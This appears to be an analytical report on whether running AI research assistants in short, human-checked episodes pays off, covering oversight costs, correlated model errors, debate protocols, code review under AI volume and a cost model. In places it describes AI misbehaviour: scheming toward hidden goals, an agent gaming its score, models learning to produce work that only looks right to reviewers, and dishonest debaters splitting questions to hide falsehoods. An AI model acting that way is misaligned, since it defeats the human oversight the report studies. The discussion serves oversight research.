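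When agents working at the same time failed on a clashing pair, both halves had passed their own tests in 58% of cases. Nearly all of these failures caused a merge conflict, which a programmer would notice. Failures were harder to notice in pairs that had to share something. In 53% of those failures, the code merged without a conflict but didn't work, because the halves used different names or formats. Research reports have no merging software to flag conflicts, so errors in joining their parts are probably more like these.

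These percentages don't measure how often joining errors happen, because Mediratta and colleagues kept only pairs that needed real coordination. Short episodes also normally run one after another. When the second agent started from the first one's finished code, the success rates recovered to 54% and 77%. Across six set-ups with other models, agents working in turn did as well on average as a single agent. Working in sequence therefore seems to prevent most joining errors of this kind, at least with two agents.

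It did cause a different problem. On the clashing pairs, the second agent overwrote much of the first one's work in 23% of hand-offs. When that happened, the first request succeeded in only 37% of runs, compared with 73% otherwise. Giving agents the history of earlier edits doubled the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30% across both kinds of pair. The agents often mistook the earlier edits for failed attempts at their own task. A handover in the interpretability study should therefore list what the assistant did and explain what each choice was for.

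Letting agents talk to each other is not enough either. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents related programming tasks and a way to send messages. The messages reduced merge conflicts but did not raise the success rate. Agents broke commitments, replied too late, or misjudged what their partner was doing. Pairs using GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are weaker than today's models, succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both tasks.

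*Natural Language based Specification and Verification* (2026) compares how well language models found memory faults when they examined a program as a whole and when they reasoned from plain-language summaries of its parts. On one large set of programs, working from summaries cut Claude Sonnet 4.6's false alarms from 153 to 96, and it missed no faults either way. Another model's false alarms rose from 63 to 137, though it missed fewer faults. A third raised fewer false alarms but missed 25 faults instead of 4. If a summary leaves out a condition, every later conclusion that relies on that summary can be wrong. A supervisor who remembers only her notes on the first ten episodes would have the same problem.

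### Judgements that have no clear test

The calculation also assumed that a careful reader can recognise an error. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues at the AI Security Institute, a UK government body, argue that this is false for many of the most important errors in alignment research. They assume that the AI is not trying to sabotage the research, so their argument would hold even if short episodes completely removed the risk of scheming.

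They consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to establish whether the next is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. They define scheming broadly, as covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Producing this estimate involves what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, though some are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. A task is hard to supervise when people's judgement of the answer is systematically flawed, so asking more people or asking them again doesn't help much.

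One such task is deciding what a measurement shows. Nobody can safely test whether a powerful model would cause a disaster if it had the chance, so researchers measure substitutes, such as its honesty in an artificial test, and judge how much these reveal about that risk. Mistakes in this judgment produce output-level failures, in which a single piece of research reaches a wrong conclusion and nobody notices.

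Another task is combining many findings into one estimate. Bowkis and colleagues call mistakes in this step aggregation-level failures, and they can happen even if every finding is correct within its stated uncertainty. Every part also passes inspection when there is a joining error in the interpretability study, but that is usually a definite mistake that someone could find by reading the right two records. An aggregation failure is a mistake about how much confidence the findings justify together, and there may be no record that shows it.

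Science has often recovered from poor judgement. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until later experiments and theory led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing corrects many errors, but they think alignment research can't rely on it, because the test that exposes the error may be the release of a dangerous model. This concern applies most strongly to a final decision about safety, whereas if the interpretability team misidentifies ten components, a later study may well correct the mistake.

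Carlsmith is more hopeful about empirical alignment research because people have a good record of judging ordinary science. In its August study of automated researchers, Anthropic also responds to Bowkis and colleagues, noting that it scored its agents' work with objective benchmarks rather than fallible human judgement. That is a fair answer for those tasks, but it doesn't settle how much a better score on a deception benchmark shows about deception in general, which is the kind of judgement that worries Bowkis and colleagues.

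### Why an AI's mistakes may be harder to spot

People make errors of judgement too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why an AI's may be harder to find.

Developers train models partly on human approval, which rewards work that looks right to the people judging it, so the errors that remain will tend to be those that reviewers miss. Short episodes don't remove this pressure, and they could increase it. In Carlsmith's proposal, an AI earns reward for each step its supervisor approves, so it would have many more chances to learn what the supervisor misses.

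This also weakens the earlier calculation. Suppose the supervisor can't recognise a fifth of all errors, however short the piece she checks, and catches the rest at the same rates as before. The chance of an undetected error rises from 18% to 43% with separate checks, and from 64% to 71% with one reading of the whole. Separate checks are still better, but the gap shrinks from 46 percentage points to 28.

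AI systems may also make mistakes that no human researcher would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the target model that it is being tested. Short episodes should help here, because a reader is more likely to notice an odd name among five files than among five hundred. They would help less with subtler leaks. Models can sometimes recognise who wrote a text from small stylistic clues that a person wouldn't think to look for.

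Future solutions may rest on arguments that people can't follow. Cutting an argument into short steps helps if it is too long to follow, but not if a step depends on a concept no reader understands.

The volume of research is another concern. An assessment that draws on hundreds of AI-written papers can contain connections that nobody has traced, and reviewers under pressure to read quickly will miss more. Having a person read every output limits the volume, because a laboratory then can't produce research faster than people can read it. But short episodes also split the same amount of research into more outputs, which leaves more possible connections to track.

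The remaining reason is that copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes. Starting each episode afresh removes one shared influence, because an agent doesn't inherit a mistaken idea from earlier in the run unless someone passes it on. In Arcadia Impact's experiments, one agent stopped gaming its score for a while after restarting with an empty context. But all twenty episodes still use a model with the same training, and splitting the work may hide this by making the results look independent.

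### When many findings count as few

Errors that occur together can do less harm than independent ones. The steps of a study form a chain, so one error can spoil the result. If each of 20 steps had a 10% chance of error and the errors always occurred together, 90% of studies would be free of errors before any checking, compared with only 12% if the errors were independent.

Shared errors do harm when several findings are supposed to support the same conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rest on one theory of how AI agents behave. To use invented numbers, suppose scheming and not scheming start out equally likely, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the ten results are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But if, after all ten papers, there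 is still a 20% chance that the theory is wrong and the results are not evidence either way, the chance of scheming is about 10%. Someone could check all ten papers, find nothing wrong with any of them, and still be far too confident that the model is not scheming.

Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on over 14,000 multiple-choice questions with four possible answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choices among the three wrong answers would match a third of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably match more often than chance too. But the overlap was greater between more accurate models, even from different companies, which suggests that better models won't solve the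 problem.

Forecasting allows a rough comparison with people. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three companies' models on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. If n forecasts have errors of equal size and every pair of errors has a correlation of r, their average is as accurate as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and twenty would be equivalent to 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1. These figures apply when a team has several copies of a model judge the same result. They don't apply directly to twenty episodes of a study, because those answer different questions.

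Taking a vote among models has the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but it was often outvoted.

Joshua Clymer makes a more optimistic proposal in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025). He suggests training agents to improve their beliefs in response to evidence, using questions on which the human graders have no strong views. Developers could train several agents under slightly different conditions and consult them as a "parliament of advisors". He expects the advice to be imperfect but to lead to better conclusions than people would reach alone, and he accepts that the plan fails if the agents are seriously misaligned.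 But if models from different companies already share so many errors, agents trained in slightly different ways by one company would probably share more.

Overlapping evidence is already a practical difficulty. An outside team reviewing Google DeepMind's argument that its models were incapable of scheming tried to weigh each piece of evidence formally. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that this produced no directly useful result, partly because the pieces were "overlapping and non-independent". In that case, though, judging individual findings was a bigger problem than combining them, since the main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether their results would hold in real use.

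### Splitting judgements as a method of oversight

Defenders of short episodes can reply that splitting a hard judgement into easier ones is a leading idea for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. In AI debate, for example, two AI systems argue about whether an answer is right, and a person judges. The debaters narrow the dispute until it depends on one point that the person can settle, so she doesn't have to check the rest. Geoffrey Irving, who helped propose debate in 2018, also co-wrote *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*.

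Bowkis and colleagues agree that splitting a judgement helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole. They consider it an open question how often this is true of alignment research, because some parts will still need judgement. For instance, a person might have to decide how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to the model a company wants to release. Experts may disagree about that, and a mistake would affect every conclusion that relies on the experiment.

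Bowkis and colleagues also have doubts about putting the answers back together. Debate was designed for arguments in which the conclusion follows if every part is true. In a safety assessment, each part is a probability, and the probabilities depend on one another in ways that may be unknown. They conclude that existing methods don't handle this satisfactorily.

A dishonest AI can also choose the parts to its own advantage. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes how a debater can split an easy question into claims so hard that its opponent can't find the false one, even when the opponent knows there is one. This also happened in earlier experiments. The paper proposes new rules that prevent it for problems that split into parts in a sufficiently stable way, and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler method with stronger guarantees for the same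 class of problems. Neither paper shows that research questions belong to that class. For the interpretability study, this risk is a reason to have a person decide how to divide the work, or at least to be suspicious if an assistant proposes a division that leaves her with pieces she can't judge.

Some experiments support debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) found that training with debate made models less likely to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses, but warns that results may differ on tasks without clear answers. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which debate outperformed the other oversight games tested, though all of them succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. Judging an AI's work step by step has a limit similar to the one on debate training. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), it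 has worked best in mathematics, where someone can verify the answer at each step, while open-ended work often has no such answers.

Short episodes don't automatically divide judgements in this way. A team usually ends an episode at a convenient stopping point, such as after collecting the statements or ranking the components. The supervisor can approve all twenty outputs and be no closer to deciding whether the model "knows" that a statement is false. To make that decision easier, the team would have to plan episodes around it. One episode might test whether the components respond to false statements when no user is present, and another whether they respond equally to statements the model has never seen. The supervisor would still have to decide what the results mean together.

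Bowkis and colleagues suggest a way to reduce the number of findings that someone has to combine. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new pieces of work designed to capture its findings. Developers would score these by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. People would have less to read and fewer connections to trace, but new work that reproduced wrong conclusions could still score highly, because the score would measure only agreement with the original research.

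## Does cheaper checking survive when many short outputs arrive?

Checking each output faster lowers the total time spent checking only if the number of outputs stays about the same. Suppose the supervisor needs ten hours to check the interpretability study as a single report and 7.4 hours to check it as twenty short outputs (the figure for k = 1.1, not counting reminders). If faster checking encourages the team to run 35% more studies, she is back to ten hours, and if the team runs twice as many, she needs almost fifteen.

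She gets more research for those hours, so the saving is still worth having. But if she has only ten hours, she can read about two thirds of the short outputs from two studies, and the rest have to wait or go through unread. If close reading catches 70% of the errors in short outputs and 50% of those in a long report, she catches about 47% of the errors overall. That is much better than the 25% she would catch if two long reports arrived and she had time to read only one, but slightly worse than the 50% she caught when she had a single long report and read all of it.

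Outputs also wait longer as more arrive. In the standard formula for a queue with random arrivals and one person checking, the average time from an output's arrival to the end of its check is 1/(μ − λ) days, where μ is the number she can check in a day and λ is the number that arrive. If she can check ten a day, the average is half a day when eight arrive and two days when nine and a half arrive. Cutting the time per check by a fifth raises μ to 12.5 and reduces the two days to a third of a day, but the average is back to two days once twelve arrive.

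Short episodes multiply these delays, because the next episode can't start until the supervisor has read the previous output. Twenty checks in a row, at half a day each, take ten days. The assistants can work on other studies while they wait, so the laboratory may lose little output, but each study takes longer to finish. A team under pressure would be tempted to let some episodes start without a check.

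### A company that doubled its output

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed one mid-sized software company as its output grew. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI coding tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

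Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. By then, the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI. AI may not explain the whole rise, because He et al. compared developers with colleagues in the same months and estimated that AI had multiplied each developer's output by about 1.46. Across the company, the number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 and the number of reviewers by only 1.5, so pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

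The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, while about half continued to get an approval with no comment. The share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%.

Because there were so many more pull requests, the number with a written human comment grew by roughly two thirds, only slightly faster than the number of reviewers, while the number with no human review grew about ninefold. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. It seems that each reviewer had a fairly fixed amount of attention to give and that most of the extra work didn't receive it. But comments are an imperfect measure of checking, since a reviewer may read a pull request carefully and approve it without comment.

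Careful review also became slower. Before the rise in volume, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took at least 63 hours from first draft to decision. This figure peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall delays later fell, but mainly because more changes skipped this kind of review.

### Why stable results don't settle the question

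The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, which suggests that thinner review did not let many more faults through. The share that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. Developers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but they also opened more new features, so they seem to have been busier in general.

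He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they call the measures coarse. The acceptance rate is a weak measure of quality because the standard for acceptance may have changed. The share of changes reversed can fall just because the total number of changes grows, and the number of reversals per developer rose by about 1.4 times. Neither measure counts faults that cause a breakdown without anyone reversing the change, or code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The company may also have been more likely to label safer changes as AI-written. And somebody has to notice a fault before reversing the change, which may take longer when fewer people have read the code.

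The median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Reviewers had more changes to read, and larger ones, so the study can't show how much of the thinner review came from volume and how much from size, and it doesn't test short outputs alone.

It does show that keeping outputs fairly short is not enough to get people to read them. Sixty-one lines is tiny compared with the output of an 800-hour research run, yet about a third of these changes had no human review by the end. The company was an unusually enthusiastic user of AI, and other companies may have seen less growth in output or kept stricter review rules.

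### Approval without real checking

Many AI-written changes to public GitHub projects also show no sign that a person read them. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents. They found that 61% had no recorded review and only 16% had any visible human participation.

However, these figures probably reflect the review habits of particular projects more than special carelessness about AI. In projects with pull requests from both agents and people, humans visibly took part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. The data also leave out silent approvals, so nobody can tell how many of the seemingly unreviewed changes someone had read.

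The kind of participation differed more. Among reviewed pull requests, 25% of those written by people had only human reviewers, compared with 8% of those written by agents. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix a failing test. A person who gives such an instruction has taken part in the review but may not have judged the code.

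*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) uses 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects to examine how AI reviewers change the human part of code review. Decisions became faster in projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually and in those that took up AI agents quickly, but not significantly faster in projects that had already relied heavily on earlier AI reviewers. When an agent reviewed first or several agents took part, the agents usually posted a summary of the change, and a person then added one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project accepted the change.

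This is an efficient way to reach a decision, but it looks like the mistake people made when supervising web agents, when they accepted wrong answers because the process seemed reasonable. Decisions were faster, but reviews were no better on the measures Zhong and colleagues used. Those measures track signs of a poor review process rather than counting faults, and one sign accounted for most of the difference between human and AI-assisted reviews. That sign appears when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's changes, which is almost bound to happen if one AI tool reviews everything. So there is no evidence that AI reviewers improved quality, and only weak evidence that they harmed it.

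### What reviewers say about AI-written code

Reviewers report more strain than these records show. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590 in July and August 2026. In the survey, 56% said that keeping up with the volume of reviewing had become harder since developers began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier.

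About 27% of respondents came across subtly wrong code in at least half of their recent reviews, and 40% said it had become more frequent, compared with 26% who said it had become less frequent. One interviewee described an AI-written change that fixed a problem but broke the way nearly everyone viewed their email, which the team noticed only after accepting the change. Such code can pass its tests and do what its author asked, so a reviewer has to know about other parts of the program to see what is wrong.

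Reviewers also had less help in deciding where to look. One developer used to read changes less closely when they came from a colleague with a good record, but now felt every change needed the scrutiny he would give an intern's work. Almost half of respondents said authors had become less able to explain their own changes, while a quarter said they had become more able. And 47% said reviews less thorough than they wanted had become more common, while 19% said they had become less common.

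These are opinions, and only 9% of the developers who received the survey gave usable answers. Respondents may also remember the period before AI as easier than it was. More of them said that descriptions lacking important context had become rarer than said they had become more common, so not everything had become worse. But the answers suggest that reviewers are reading less carefully while errors are becoming harder to see.

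The survey results also offer some support for short outputs. Large changes were the most frequent problem, and 60% said they had become more common. But only 18% of respondents had seen a team block changes above a certain size or complexity, and developers more often chose other remedies as the most helpful. Their top choice was having authors review their own work, with an AI tool or by hand, before asking someone else to. Asking authors to explain their intentions came a close second. In the interpretability study, an assistant could do both at the end of each episode, though the supervisor would then have to decide how far to trust its account.

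### When it pays not to check

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, offer an economic explanation of why people might check less. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) They argue that the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and accumulated knowledge grow, but the cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly. Verification depends on human time and experience, and on how long it takes to find out whether something worked. The range of tasks that AI can do cheaply therefore grows faster than the range that people can afford to check.

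In their account, the first popular AI products were chat, images and short pieces of code because people could judge these in seconds. Longer tasks can't be judged that quickly, but competition still pushes companies to use AI for them, so some work is easy to produce but too laborious to check. A company that uses such work unchecked benefits at once, while other people bear part of the harm if the work is wrong.

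Suppose checking a report would cost a laboratory $1,000 in staff time. The report has a 30% chance of containing a serious error, and relying on the error would cost the laboratory $2,000. Even a perfect check would save only $600 on average, so the laboratory would lose money by checking. If the error would also cost other people $20,000, the expected harm to them is $6,000, but the laboratory would still lose money by checking because it doesn't have to pay for that harm.

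Splitting the report into twenty outputs changes the decision only if it brings the total cost of checking below $600. If k is 1.1, the twenty checks cost about $740, so the laboratory still has no financial reason to do them. If k is 1.5, they cost about $220, and checking is worth the money. If k is exactly 1, splitting makes no difference, because each piece costs a twentieth as much to check but also contains only about a twentieth of the risk.

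The cost of producing the report doesn't enter this comparison, but cheaper production still matters because the same reviewers then have more outputs to check, which makes an hour of their time more valuable. If it became three times as valuable, the $220 would become about $670, and the laboratory would again stop checking. A saving at today's volume can therefore disappear at a higher one, even if each output takes as long to check as before.

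Catalini and colleagues also expect the supply of good reviewers to shrink. People become experts partly by doing routine work, so automating that work removes the training that future reviewers need. Newman and colleagues may have found an early sign of this. In their survey, 62% of respondents said reviews felt less like a chance to mentor authors than before, and 19% disagreed.

The theory fits part of what happened at the company that doubled its output, where human checking declined as production became easier. But the company mostly replaced human review with AI review, and the share of reversals didn't rise. Catalini and colleagues expect the harm to build up where ordinary measures don't capture it, so the steady share of reversals is not strong evidence against their theory, and the theory is hard to test for the same reason.

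### How well AI can check long work

If an AI could check a long run as reliably as a person, the scarcity of human time would matter much less. Most of the developers in the survey by Newman and colleagues already used AI for reviewing, and most of those asked thought it made their reviews better and faster. But those who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up, probably because developers with the heaviest loads had the most reason to try it. Over half said AI comments missed important issues in at least half of their reviews.

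More elaborate systems do better than a single AI reading the result. *VeriHarness* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes one for long office tasks, such as preparing a financial report from a folder of documents. The same model does the task ten times, and then copies of it check the results. One copy uses the source files to try to settle claims on which the attempts disagree. Another looks for mistakes in claims on which all the attempts agree, and for requirements that they all missed. A third uses both sets of findings to pick the best attempt and revise it.

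In the worked example, two attempts give a company's revenue as 100 million and a third gives it as 120 million. The version history settles the disagreement by showing that the lower figure came from a draft. All three attempts also give the amount in dollars when it should be in euros, and only the copy that checks the claims they share finds this error.

Across five sets of tasks, the system outscored a single attempt by 6.4 points when Claude Opus 4.8 did the work, and by 6.2 when Gemini 3.5 Flash did it. Choosing the best attempt without revising it gained a little over four points. An AI checker with the same files and tools but without the special procedure gained about half as much, so the procedure mattered as well as what the checker could look up.

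The gain is useful, but people still need to check the outputs. On one set of tasks, 34% of the values that all ten attempts agreed on were wrong, so agreement was a poor reason to trust an answer. The system is also expensive, since the researchers spent over $100,000 on about 26,000 attempts. That is roughly $4 each, or $40 for ten attempts before any checking. Because the system compares claims with source files, it would help less with judgements that can't be checked against a file.

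AI checking can be much cheaper than this. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate AI critic that started with an empty context, inspected a coding agent's finished work and sent its findings back for repair. Across seven models, the critic raised the average share of command-line tasks solved by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points, depending on the design, and added 13% to 25% to the cost. Telling agents that their work was not finished and making them check it again cost 60% to 76% more and gained only 2.1 to 6.0 points.

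### What AI checking does to the case for short episodes

Cheap and reliable AI checkers would make short episodes less useful, because they would leave less human reading to save. At k = 1.1, short outputs save the supervisor 2.6 hours on a ten-hour check. If an AI checker lets her read only the tenth of the work that it flags, she needs one hour for the long run and about 45 minutes for the short outputs. The saving falls to about 16 minutes, while the apparent loss stays the same. If that loss is 13 hours, the share recovered through easier checking falls from 20% to 2%.

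AI checkers may also do better on short outputs, which would keep part of the advantage. In the tests of finding the faulty step in an agent's log, every method did best on the shortest logs. But AI checking time costs far less than a person's, so even a large cut in it would save less money than a small cut in human reading time.

The calculation changes if the checker has the same blind spots as the AI that did the work. Suppose 10% of outputs contain an error. If the checker misses a fifth of the errors at random, 2% of outputs have an error that gets through. If it misses a third of the errors because it would have made the same mistakes, and a fifth of the rest at random, the figure rises to 4.7%. A supervisor who reads only flagged work will never see those errors, however short the outputs are. To find them, she has to read work that the checker has passed, so the time that short outputs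 save her matters again.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to verify AI produces false confidence for this reason, and the earlier evidence that models tend to choose the same wrong answers supports them. But a closely related checker can still be useful. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used Qwen3.7-Plus as the critic for all seven models, and with one design its close relative Qwen3.7-Max improved the most, by 19 percentage points. The critic started afresh and ran its own tests, so it could catch mistakes that the first model made but would not always repeat. This is less likely to work for errors of judgement, which tests do not expose. It is also a poor defence against scheming, because a copy of a scheming AI may share its aim as well as its weaknesses.

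A team could measure the problem by having a person read a random sample of the outputs that the AI checker passed. If 5% of them contain an error and she recognises half of the errors she reads, she has about a 72% chance of catching at least one in a sample of fifty. Short outputs make this sampling easier because she can read each one without working through days of earlier decisions. To find errors made in joining the outputs, she would also need to read a sample of finished studies from beginning to end.

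## How much of the lost productivity is regained, and what stays out of reach?

Easier checking helps only with work that a team can do in short episodes. Whether a research task can be done this way depends mainly on how much information about the earlier work the next assistant needs, and on whether a person can judge an output before the rest is finished.

### Which work can be split

The job of collecting the false statements for the interpretability study is easy to divide. Ten assistants could each collect statements on one subject, working from the same half page of instructions, and the supervisor could check each list without looking at the others.

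Ranking the components and then testing the top ten can be divided between two episodes, but this adds work. The assistant that runs the tests needs to know how the earlier one measured activity, which components it left out, and why. If two components scored highly only because of a recording fault and the handover doesn't mention it, the new assistant may spend its whole episode on them. Preventing this requires a fuller handover, which takes time to write and read.

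Following up a surprising result may be impossible to split into short episodes. Suppose the model stops agreeing with false statements when the team switches off the ten components, but starts again when users phrase the statements differently, because other components now produce the same behavior. To find those components, an assistant may need hundreds of small measurements, each chosen based on the last few. After half a day it has some unexplained measurements and some hunches. The supervisor can't tell whether these will lead to an answer, and a handover that kept everything useful would be almost as long as the full record.

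The length of a task is a poor guide to whether it can be split into shorter ones. Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Marathoner*, trained a model to work for more than ten hours at a time. To make long enough training tasks, they chained together five randomly chosen programming jobs, each with its own code and tests. A team could divide such a long task back into the five jobs and lose almost nothing.

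There is also evidence that research can continue despite frequent restarts. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes a ten-day AI research project with about 40 experiments, in which the agents' context was reset 47 times. The agents carried on from files of limited length, much as an assistant in a short episode starts from a handover. The project also included 30 adversarial reviews, deliberate attempts to find faults in the work, which led to seven critical findings. Nobody repeated this single project with an unbroken context, so it doesn't show how much productivity was lost to the restarts. The design also assumes that no person checks each step, whereas in short episodes those checks take time on top of the restarts.

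In *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), David Africa sorts alignment research by how easily AI could automate it. He expected that within 6 to 12 months of March 2026, AI would take over nearly all well-specified technical work, such as training a standard interpretability tool on a given part of a network. Splitting this work into short episodes should usually lose little productivity, because the specification already serves as a handover.

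Africa expected much less progress in turning vague worries into precise questions, such as defining "deceptive alignment" clearly enough to test for it. He thought AI might roughly double the speed of this work over the next 18 months by suggesting, say, twenty possible definitions for a person to evaluate. Suggesting definitions already takes only a short episode, so the restriction would slow this work only slightly.

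The restriction should reduce productivity most in open-ended technical work, such as working out what a feature inside a network represents. AI can increasingly do this work alone, and each step depends on the result of the last. Africa thinks the main bottleneck in alignment research is finding precise questions, and if he is right, slower technical work would hold the field back less than the lost hours suggest. But this is one researcher's judgement, and he calls the quantitative evidence on forming precise questions thin.

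### Long runs often fail too

Work that doesn't fit into short episodes counts as lost productivity only if agents can do it in long runs. In *SWE-Marathon*, Desai, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 20 technical tasks that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as building a C compiler or improving a small language model through further training. They favoured tasks that are hard to divide into small independent parts. They ran 13 combinations of a model and its supporting software five times on each task, for a total of 1,300 runs, with time limits of two to ten hours.

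No combination succeeded in more than 30% of its runs. Desai gave 26% as the best rate in a talk about the benchmark, and the public leaderboard has changed since then. The models included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and stronger models have come out since.

The scoring was also strict. One agent building the compiler stopped with 778 of 780 visible tests passing and scored zero. Another agent built a copy of the chat service Slack that passed the technical checks but left users stuck at the registration window.

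Some results suggest that agents would benefit from starting afresh more often. With Claude Code, one of the programs that run the agents, the success rate was 41.9% in runs where the agent rarely repeated the same action many times in a row, and 3.2% in runs where it did so most. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which web agents succeeded on 40–50% of short tasks but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks were part of a longer history. If long histories cause these failures, short episodes have an advantage unrelated to checking, and they lose less productivity than the extra set-up would suggest.

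Other results suggest that restarting hurts performance. With a program called Terminus 2, none of the 71 scored runs with a summarised context succeeded, compared with 8.9% of the others. If a summary can lose something the agent needs, so can a handover. But stuck agents tend to repeat themselves and fill up their context, so task difficulty could explain both this result and the one for Claude Code.

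*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) tested 15 frontier models on 77 long computer tasks and found that a main difficulty was preserving progress and turning partial solutions into finished ones. Short episodes would leave much of that finishing to people. Neither benchmark tested the same tasks in short episodes, so the results show that long runs are unreliable but don't show whether short episodes would do better.

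### How much human help agents need now

People also spend time on tasks that agents complete successfully. In OpenAI's September report, people intervened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the uncertain cases.

A researcher who already steps in partway through a task would lose less by having to stop at planned points. But four hours is the size of a single episode in the interpretability study, so the supervisor might have to help during some episodes as well as between them. OpenAI did not report how long the interventions took, and each could have been a one-sentence correction or an hour of debugging.

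A longer project gives a rough idea of how many hours supervision takes. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent carried out about ten weeks of research on neural network design. During the active phases, a person spent one to two hours a day watching for problems and getting the agent moving again. If every weekday was active, that comes to 50 to 100 hours, on top of the specific interventions the researchers recorded. They do not claim the project was cheaper than employing a human researcher.

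About 90% of the ten weeks was spent waiting for computers or for training to finish. A person could have checked the latest results during those waits, so short episodes need not have delayed the project much. They would, however, have taken more of the person's time.

### A sum with assumed numbers

The following calculation puts the costs and benefits together, using made-up numbers. It measures the value a team gets from each hour of human work:

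net value per human hour = s × (1 − u(1 + D)) / h

Here s is the share of the wanted work that the method can do, and h is the human hours per result. The undetected-error rate, u, is the share of results that contain a mistake nobody catches. D is the harm one such mistake does, as a multiple of the value of a sound result.

A sound result is worth 1, and a result with an undetected error is worth −D. If u is the share of results with undetected errors, the average value of a result is (1 − u) − uD, or 1 − u(1 + D). If D is 2, relying on one wrong finding cancels out the value of two sound ones, as might happen if another team wasted two studies' worth of effort on the wrong components.

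| Assumed input | Long run | Short episodes | Short episodes if checking were no easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wanted work that fits (s) | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Hours directing the work and joining outputs | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hours checking | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total human hours per result (h) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| Undetected-error rate (u) | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Net value per human hour if D = 2 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

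Without easier checking, short episodes are worth 0.37 less than the long run, and this difference is the apparent loss. Easier checking raises the value of short episodes from 0.33 to 0.44, a gain of 0.11, which recovers about 30% of the apparent loss.

Most of that gain comes from catching more errors. If people checked short outputs faster but missed just as many errors, they would regain only 6% of the lost productivity. If they caught more errors but took as long as before, they would regain about 23%.

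Better checking can't recover the whole loss under these assumptions. If people caught every error in the same 1.4 hours, 46% of the loss would be recovered. If checking short outputs took no time but 4% of results still contained an undetected error, the net value would be 0.68, slightly below the long run's 0.70. The rest of the loss comes from work that doesn't fit into short episodes and the extra time people spend directing the episodes and joining their outputs.

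### Changing the assumptions

The share of lost productivity recovered varies widely with the inputs. Each row below changes only the inputs it names and keeps the others at their starting values, so D = 2 unless the row gives another value.

| Assumption | Long run | Short episodes | No easier checking | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 30% |
| Other short tasks of equal value fill the freed time (s = 1) | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 69% |
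| Directing and joining take 1.2 hours | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 21% |
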